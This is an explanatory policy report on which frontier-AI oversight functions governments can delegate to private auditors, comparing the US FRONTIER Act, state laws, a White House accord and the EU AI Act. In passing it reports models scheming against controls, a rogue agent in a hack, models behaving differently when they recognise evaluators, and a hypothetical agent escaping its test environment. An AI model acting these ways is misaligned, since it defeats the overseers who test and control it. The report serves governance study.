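# Which AI oversight functions can safely be delegated to private third-party auditors

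## What overseeing a frontier AI model involves

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is within a year of the state of the art, while some laws include models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations. Overseeing these models means finding out what they can do, checking how their developers control them, and intervening when the controls are too weak. Developers do most of this work themselves, governments do some, and private organisations do a growing share.

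SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed a voluntary accord with the White House, have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The phrase "monitor model safety" also doesn't specify what an auditor may decide. An auditor could run tests and hand over the results, certify that a company kept its promises, or rule that a model is safe enough to release. A government that wants to rely on this work now has to decide which of these tasks it can leave to a private auditor and which it must do itself.

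### The eight oversight functions

A third-party auditor is an organisation outside both the developer and the government that examines a developer's models or practices. It may be well suited to some of the eight oversight functions below and a poor choice for others.

Suppose a company called Larkfield is about to release a model called L4. Larkfield has a safety framework, a developer's written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. In it, the company promises to test how much every model could help someone make a biological weapon.

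1. *Setting rules.* A legislature requires Larkfield and its competitors to test new models for biological risk before release and to block dangerous requests.
2. *Designing tests.* Biologists write a set of laboratory-planning tasks that would show whether L4 gives a novice real help, and decide how to score the answers.
3. *Running tests.* Evaluators put the tasks to L4, with its safeguards on and then off, and record what it does.
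4. *Checking compliance.* An auditor goes through Larkfield's records to see whether the company ran the tests it promised, on the version of L4 that it plans to sell.
5. *Judging adequacy.* Someone decides whether L4's safeguards reduce the biological risk enough for the release to go ahead.
6. *Licensing auditors.* An agency examines the auditor's staff, methods and finances, and decides whether it may audit Larkfield at all.
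7. *Investigating incidents.* Three weeks after release a user gets past the safeguards, and investigators work out from Larkfield's logs how it happened and who knew.
8. *Issuing orders or penalties.* An agency orders Larkfield to withdraw L4 until it repairs the safeguards, and fines the company for reporting the incident late.

A mistake in one function affects those later in the list. If the biologists leave out the laboratory step at which novices usually fail, whoever judges adequacy will know too little, even if the evaluators run every task correctly and the auditor confirms that they did. The functions also differ in whether they bind the developer. Larkfield may use or ignore a test result, but it must obey an order to withdraw L4 even if it disagrees.

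### Three activities that share the name "auditing"

People use the word "auditing" for testing a model, for checking a company's compliance, and for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These activities address different questions and require different evidence.

Testing a model means designing and running tests to find out what the system does under given conditions. Brundage and colleagues call this evaluation, a word they also use for measuring the organisations that operate the models. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its safety framework or the law requires. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues call verification, which means confirming a specific claim or commitment, such as a stated figure for training computation. An adequacy judgement is a decision on whether a developer's measures reduce risk enough. Test results and company records inform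 that decision but cannot settle it, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Judging how much risk a model poses is different from checking whether it has crossed a threshold fixed in advance, which is what a compliance check does. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined what Anthropic had written about the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A minister who heard only that "the auditor agreed with the company" would not learn that the models may have crossed the threshold.

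Testing the finished model also misses risks that arise earlier in development or outside the model itself. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its public release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A dangerous model may do damage inside the company while only staff are using it. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a rogue OpenAI agent, which arose well before there was a final version to test. Much of the risk also depends on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo, a private evaluator that was by then seeking a role inside AI companies, has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

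Models may also behave differently depending on who is questioning them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while presenting themselves as different people. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the researchers posed as employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use than it appears to be.

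For decades, the public has tended to believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors have a more modest mandate. Brundage and colleagues warn AI auditors about this "expectations gap". They also found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of AI dealt mostly with the technical systems and paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. If that continues, readers may mistake a report on a model's test scores for a judgment of the company.

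### Who does the work now

Developers' own teams write the safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether to release. They know the models best, but they work for companies that compete on speed. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

Private evaluators have gained a much closer view during 2026. Several now work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR such access in October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research specialises in whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue aims they hide from the people in charge of them. It is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert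 the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The same OpenAI programme includes METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce will check the design of OpenAI's tests more than any one model. It will spend six weeks studying the quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

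The depth of this access is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

Commercial firms are newer to the field. Accenture, a large consulting company, will use its AI business, Faculty, to evaluate Anthropic's models. The work includes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

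Three public bodies matter most in overseeing frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards institute within the Commerce Department. The department recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Brundage and colleagues credit CAISI and UK AISI with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike CAISI, it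 has the force of law behind its requests, since the Commission can fine developers.

### Why governments look outside

The most obvious reason is pay, since developers offer experienced AI researchers far more than public salary scales allow. Public budgets for this work are also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, an average of at least $200 million a year per company, or at least twenty times CAISI's budget.

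The work also requires a range of specialists that few agencies employ. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Models also change within months, which makes the shortage worse, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build expertise at scale and keep adapting it to new designs. Private auditors face the same shortage but can hire faster and pay more, so they have only a relative advantage in expertise.

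When a government body works through voluntary agreements, as CAISI does, the developer decides how much to show. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that trusted evaluators can study the material and report their reasoned conclusions. This helps a government only to the extent that the evaluators are allowed to share what they saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An official who reads the public version can learn what METR concluded but must take much of the basis for those conclusions on trust.

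Brundage and colleagues also argue that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. But they would have governments set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Several co-authors work at organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and even they leave these powers with the state.

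### How delegation fails

Capture happens when an auditor or regulator serves the interests of those it checks instead of the public's. For example, an auditor that gets half its income from Larkfield might downgrade a finding from "serious" to "minor" shortly before its contract comes up for renewal. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Friendship can also lead to capture. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some private evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Those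 critics are alleging bias rather than capture, because the movement is not the party under audit.

Capacity loss is a government's loss of the staff and knowledge it needs to judge delegated work. Suppose an agency pays auditors to test models like L4 for five years, and its own biologists leave during that time. If an auditor then passes L4 on tasks that were too easy, nobody at the agency can tell. An agency may also start with little capacity. CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. ABC News reports that CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, although NIST lists a CAISI draft on evaluation practices as open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Three of CAISI's senior officials are due to move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency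 officials to move to White House* (2026).

An accountability gap exists when harm follows a wrong audit and no one has to answer for it. Suppose a criminal uses L4 in an attack. Larkfield points to its clean audit, the auditor replies that Larkfield withheld the relevant logs, and the agency says it never examined the model. All three may be telling the truth, and the victims have nobody to hold responsible. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability. But this is only a public statement, and a victim seeking compensation would need a law or contract that a court could enforce.

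## What laws and bills assign to private auditors

American lawmakers who want private organisations to check AI developers have mostly drawn on one family of proposals. Under these proposals, a government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private bodies to check whether developers achieve them, and leaves most of the technical detail to those bodies. The European Union started from its product-safety law, and its public authorities do more of the oversight of frontier models themselves.

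### From regulatory markets to independent verification

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. They argued that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to voters. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes and require each company to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods.

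Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of the L4 model, operates under such a system. The legislature decides that no model may give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. One licensed regulator checks this by giving models laboratory-planning tasks, and another by studying how well the developer blocks dangerous requests. Larkfield hires whichever it prefers. If models that a regulator has passed turn out to give such help, the government takes away that regulator's licence. The legislature doesn't have to write tests, but it does have to know whether developers achieved the outcome, which is difficult when the outcome is the absence of a rare disaster.

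*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that private bodies authorised by government certify AI developers on a voluntary basis. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) over their customers' misuse of their models. A developer that thought the certificate too demanding could decline it and remain exposed to those claims.

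Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, calls the private body an independent verification organisation (IVO), the name that most American bills now use. Its proposal leaves public officials to define the acceptable outcomes, decide who may act as an IVO, and revoke the licence of one that performs badly. An IVO checks a developer's work against those outcomes but cannot fine the developer or order it to withdraw a model.

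Supporters make a serious case for this division of labour. Congress may take years to amend a statute, and a technical standard written into one would soon be out of date. King counts the absence of such standards among the FRONTIER Act's main strengths, because the verifiers can change their methods while the law stays the same. King also expects a market for verification to attract engineers from AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. An IVO would build up a track record and could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. Some of the competition might not improve safety, however. King writes that developers will avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. A slow and expensive IVO may simply be a thorough one. (Others would rely on insurers, who would charge riskier developers higher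 premiums.)

Brundage and colleagues' argument about the concentration of power also supports this model. Suppose a single agency designed the tests, ran them, judged the results and decided which models the public could use. An administration that controlled the agency could delay a company it disliked, or pass a model that its own military wanted. Outsiders would struggle to prove it, because the agency would hold all the evidence. Several independent auditors make such abuse harder, since each has its own staff and records and can contradict the official account. However, an administration can still refuse or revoke licences for political reasons, and the protection would be weak if only two or three organisations could do the work.

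### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would bring the IVO into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, cut it down from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. That draft also covered subjects like workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

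The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
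| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Retain a licensed IVO |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, puts the top tier at roughly five companies. It describes the lack of a revenue minimum in the lowest tier as an improvement, because the earlier draft would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. But King points out that a research company with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion and never reach the top tier. The middle tier also requires both revenue and spending, so such a company would have to report incidents but would not need a safety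 framework or an auditor.

King also objects to the computing threshold. Officials may raise it but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation could fall outside the law. King would let officials lower the threshold too, and would extend the law to models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules for licensing IVOs and minimum requirements for safety frameworks. CAISI had a place in the IVO system under the earlier draft but has no role in the new bill.

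### The annual compliance audit

Every large developer must hire a third party each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result.

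The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and explains any material departures from it. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor has a right to all information reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. But the developer may, to protect secrets or public safety, make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted version of the report. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted text. Together, the clauses seem to give the full report to the Under Secretary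 but not to the Attorney General, who would bring any suit over a violation.

This audit does not assess whether the framework is adequate. If Larkfield's framework promises one weak biological test for every model, and Larkfield runs that test on L4, the auditor should find that it complied. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might rule out the weakest promises, but the extent will depend on how specific the requirements are.

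### The IVO's adequacy judgement

The largest developers must also retain a licensed IVO of their choice to continuously assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The assessment covers models that only the company's own staff use, so an IVO could look for dangers that arise before release, as Apollo Research wants evaluators to do.

A licence applicant must submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The IVO therefore designs the assessment, and the government approves the design in advance. An IVO may subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, but it remains responsible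 for the result.

An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no chance to soften the text first. The developer then has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the IVO's opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary. If the IVO later concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model has gained an unexpected ability, it must report this within seven days.

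The IVO measures all this against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

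The natural way to apply this benchmark is to compare expected values. Suppose an IVO estimates that L4 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so if the IVO expects L4 to bring $10 billion in benefits, L4 passes. If a second IVO puts the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $20 billion and L4 fails. Nobody has good data for choosing between those two probabilities, so equally competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

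The bill also sets no upper limit on risk. It allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, so one with large enough expected benefits might need hardly any safeguards. The definition does not specify who must receive the benefits, so an IVO could either count or ignore Larkfield's profits when weighing benefits against a risk to people who will never use L4. The bill requires the IVO's staff to have technical qualifications, but these choices concern how a society should trade wealth against lives. The Under Secretary could narrow them by regulation, since the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise each IVO will make these choices in its plan or during its assessments.

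Failing the benchmark has mild direct consequences. The bill lists grounds for penalizing a very large developer under the IVO rules, such as not retaining an IVO, refusing it access or misrepresenting facts in a report. Failing the benchmark and rejecting the IVO's recommendations are not on the list. If Larkfield replied that it would change nothing, the IVO would call that inadequate and the Under Secretary would receive the opinion. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment, and might have made regulations that require corrective action in some circumstances. But the bill gives neither the IVO nor the Under Secretary an explicit power to stop the release.

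### Referral, emergency orders and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce is responsible for stopping a model. If an IVO determines that a model falls short of the benchmark in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that hesitates over its conclusion can delay the referral. The Secretary may also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including one too small to have an IVO.

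The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, that suspends or restricts the development, release or internal use of a model. The developer normally receives notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.

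A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must be accompanied by the department's own technical assessment using those methods. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force during the challenge unless the court decides otherwise.

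It is unclear how many dangerous models these orders could reach. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which could mean either that the disaster itself must be close or only that a foreseeable and material risk must exist today, even if the harm might take years to arrive. The looser reading would let the Secretary act against many models that an IVO has judged inadequate but that pose no threat in the coming weeks, while the stricter one would leave them out of reach. A court would probably have to choose. The choice is especially important because the bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

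Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison. For most other violations, including failing to follow the safety framework or have the annual audit, the maximum would be $1 million per violation per day. The Attorney General could sue for these smaller penalties, as could the attorneys general of states that have opted in to receive the reports. Private auditors would impose none of these sanctions. An IVO could refer violations of the verification rules to the attorneys general but could not make them sue. The bill would also shield licensed IVOs, but not compliance auditors, from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

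The bill covers incidents in less detail. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it happened. The Under Secretary must review each report and may order an IVO to make a fresh assessment. However, the bill creates no investigating body like those that examine air crashes. In practice, much of the work of investigating what went wrong could fall to an IVO that had approved the same developer's safeguards a few months before.

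### When the duties would begin, and what happens to state law

The compliance audit would start one year after enactment. The duty to retain an IVO would start later, because a developer already in the top tier would have one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June 2027. Even if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO that day, the largest developers could wait until 30 June 2028 to retain one. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin.

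The bill seems designed with this risk in mind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on how many IVOs hold licences and whether they can meet demand. It would also examine the IVOs' independence from the AI industry and recommend changes to protect it. The GAO would study the market as a whole, not re-examine individual audits.

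The preemption clause, which lets federal law displace state law, has caused the most political trouble. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the broader clause in the earlier draft. The new clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

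King describes the preemption clause as taking precedence over new state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives it a wider aim, naming three existing measures as targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "enforce" supports the sponsors' account, but "new" leaves room to argue that obligations already in force would survive. If the sponsors are right, preemption could also leave a temporary gap. The bill sets no later starting date for the clause, so states would lose their power to enforce existing rules on enactment, while federal audits would begin a year or more afterwards.

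The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The record showed no further action by early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill that month, and that he hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were by then negotiating a separate bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. When the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any bill that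 has not passed both chambers will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### State laws and experiments

States have moved faster than Congress. Illinois legislators had already passed SB 315, a frontier-safety bill, when Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors consider SB 315 closely related to their own bill, so they want federal law to replace it. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any.

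California went further on 9 September 2026, when SB 813 and AB 1405 became law. An early version of SB 813 offered a bargain much like Ball's, in which private bodies designated by the state would certify AI systems and certified developers would gain a defence against some injury claims. Legislators dropped this tort shield but kept the IVO in the final law. At least one commentator has since wrongly reported that SB 813 failed. Dropping the shield resolved the main objection to the original bill, that a private certificate could leave injured people without a remedy, but it also took away developers' main reason to volunteer.

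The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment is a much lighter control than licensing, because an agency can keep a register without deciding whether an auditor's methods work.

Connecticut has chosen to try IVOs in a pilot programme, while Virginia has chosen to study them first. For other states, a pilot could be more useful than another statute, provided the state publishes the IVOs' findings and has someone repeat part of their work. A study commits the state to nothing, and is a reasonable choice where no agency yet has staff who could judge licence applications.

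### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 has no statutory basis. It contained four commitments without dates, and the companies agreed on dates only in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan reports that by 31 December they are to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

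Each company will hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. Until the standards exist, the auditor can check the company against its published safety framework or run its own tests, but it has no agreed standard under the accord to apply. The company will write the standards itself, and a committee of its own board will review compliance with them. If Meta, for example, missed every deadline, the government could complain in public but could not impose a penalty under the accord.

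An accord can still be useful because it is quick. Six developers may have external auditors before Congress first votes on the FRONTIER Act. Legislators could then learn what access auditors need and what they charge, but only if the companies let the auditors publish.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for frontier models and ordinary AI products, and it gives private bodies a very different role in each.

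The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it and reduce the risks. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can also evaluate the model if the documents it requested are not enough to determine whether the developer complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or access to its source code.

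The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out such an evaluation for it. These experts work for the public authority, while an American IVO would work under contract with the developer it judges. They can design and run the tests, but the Commission decides what the results mean in law. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

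The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds a second group of outside evaluators. Developers can follow this voluntary document, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own staff. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic given how few qualified evaluators exist, but it means that a shortage of auditors loosens the requirement instead of delaying the release.

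Private bodies have far more authority over the AI products that the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and systems that identify people by their faces. A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has designated to assess products before sale. Where the Act requires a notified body's involvement, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system until that body has judged it adequate and issued a certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, assess their own systems instead. The main exceptions are certain biometric systems and products that already needed outside assessment under older safety laws.

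None of this is fully in operation yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU law will give a private body a veto over some medical devices, but it leaves the final decision on the most capable general-purpose models to the Commission.

### Who holds each function

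The table shows who holds each of the eight oversight functions under these schemes. The IVO model column describes Fathom's general design, which the state IVO schemes draw on.

| Function | IVO model | FRONTIER Act | White House accord | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Government sets outcomes | Congress and the Under Secretary; developers write their own frameworks | Each company | EU legislators; the Code adds detail | EU legislators; standards bodies add detail |
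| Designing tests | IVO | Developer; IVO, in a plan the Under Secretary approves | Not specified | Developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office or its experts for official evaluations | Standards bodies, provider and notified body |
| Running tests | IVO | Developer; IVO or its subcontractors | Company; perhaps its auditor | Developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office or its experts | Provider; notified body where required |
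| Checking compliance | IVO | Unlicensed auditor every year; IVO as well in the top tier | External auditor, with undefined scope; board committee | AI Office | Provider or notified body; national authorities after sale |
| Judging adequacy | IVO, against the government's outcomes | IVO in the top tier, otherwise the developer; the Secretary if the risk is imminent | Company | Developer first; the Commission can overrule it | Provider or notified body |
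| Licensing auditors | Government | Under Secretary for IVOs; nobody for compliance auditors | Nobody | No licence; the Commission appoints its own experts | National authorities |
| Investigating incidents | Not specified | Under Secretary reviews reports and can order an IVO assessment | Not specified | AI Office and national authorities | National authorities |
| Issuing orders or penalties | Government | The Secretary issues emergency orders; attorneys general sue for penalties | Nobody | Commission | National authorities; a notified body can withdraw its certificate |

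## Testing a function against the inherently governmental rule

The FRONTIER Act would leave emergency orders to federal officials and let private verifiers judge safeguards, though its sponsors could have divided the work differently. US procurement law already reserves "inherently governmental functions" for federal employees. The rule applies to agencies that hire contractors, so it doesn't bind an auditor that a developer hires. It is still useful for sorting the eight oversight functions, because it separates helping a government decide from deciding for it.

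### The definition

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (the FAIR Act) defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. That definition is close to circular, but the Act specifies that the term covers using discretion in applying federal authority and making value judgements in decisions for the government. The term also covers binding the United States to act or not to act, and significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons. It normally excludes gathering information for officials, giving them advice or recommendations, and routine internal services such as running a cafeteria.

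An order for Larkfield, the invented developer, to withdraw its L4 model would significantly affect the company's property, so it falls within the definition of an inherently governmental function. A report to officials on what L4 did in a test normally falls outside that definition.

In 2009 a presidential memorandum warned that the line between governmental and commercial work had blurred. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). About 30,000 people sent the office a form letter asking it to reserve much more work for government employees. It refused, partly because agencies would then lose access to contractors' expertise.

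### The two tests

An agency first checks the statutes and the letter's list of reserved functions, which includes controlling prosecutions and deciding the content of regulations. It may not contract out work that appears in either. The agency applies two tests to any other work, and work that meets either test is inherently governmental.

The "nature of the function" test covers the exercise of sovereign powers, such as arresting someone or sentencing them to prison. It doesn't matter how much discretion is involved, so a contractor could not fine Larkfield even if a formula fixed the amount. The office conceded that this test may have limited value, since governments exercise sovereign power in many ways.

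The "exercise of discretion" test covers choices that commit the government to one course of action when others are available. A contractor may still make such a choice if existing rules or instructions set a range of acceptable decisions and officials meaningfully oversee the result, with final approval where necessary. Suppose an agency hires a laboratory to test L4 for biological risk. The laboratory may choose its techniques and how often to repeat a test, both of which the letter gives as examples of proper discretion. But if the laboratory could also clear L4 for release without guidance on what result was good enough, it would be making the government's decision.

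These limits have to work in practice. The letter gives the example of contract guards in a volatile, high-risk place, where the responsible official can't predict what will happen or specify in advance what the guards may do. Government staff may have to do the guarding instead. An AI equivalent might be a contractor with authority to decide within minutes whether to shut down an agent that has escaped its test environment.

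### Facts, decisions and rubber stamps

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy separates fact-finding, which contractors may do, from binding decisions based on the facts, which federal employees must make. For example, its policy letter lists approving federal inspections as work reserved for federal employees, and providing inspection services as work that contractors may do under special supervision.

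For example, a contractor could report that 12 of 40 novices completed a laboratory-planning task with L4's help, compared with 5 of 40 without it. An official would then decide whether the government should tolerate an increase of that size. Statements that fall between reporting and deciding are harder to classify. If the law prohibits models that give novices "substantial help", a contractor that reports substantial help is describing the evidence but also nearly deciding the case. The letter lets contractors recommend conclusions unless their work is so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it pre-empts the officials' decision.

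An official's signature doesn't fix this by itself. The office gives the example of a contractor that drafts a memorandum on whether a supplier's price is fair. A federal employee must meaningfully review the draft and approve it. The review is a "rubber stamp" if the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot independently evaluate the draft or consider alternatives to it.

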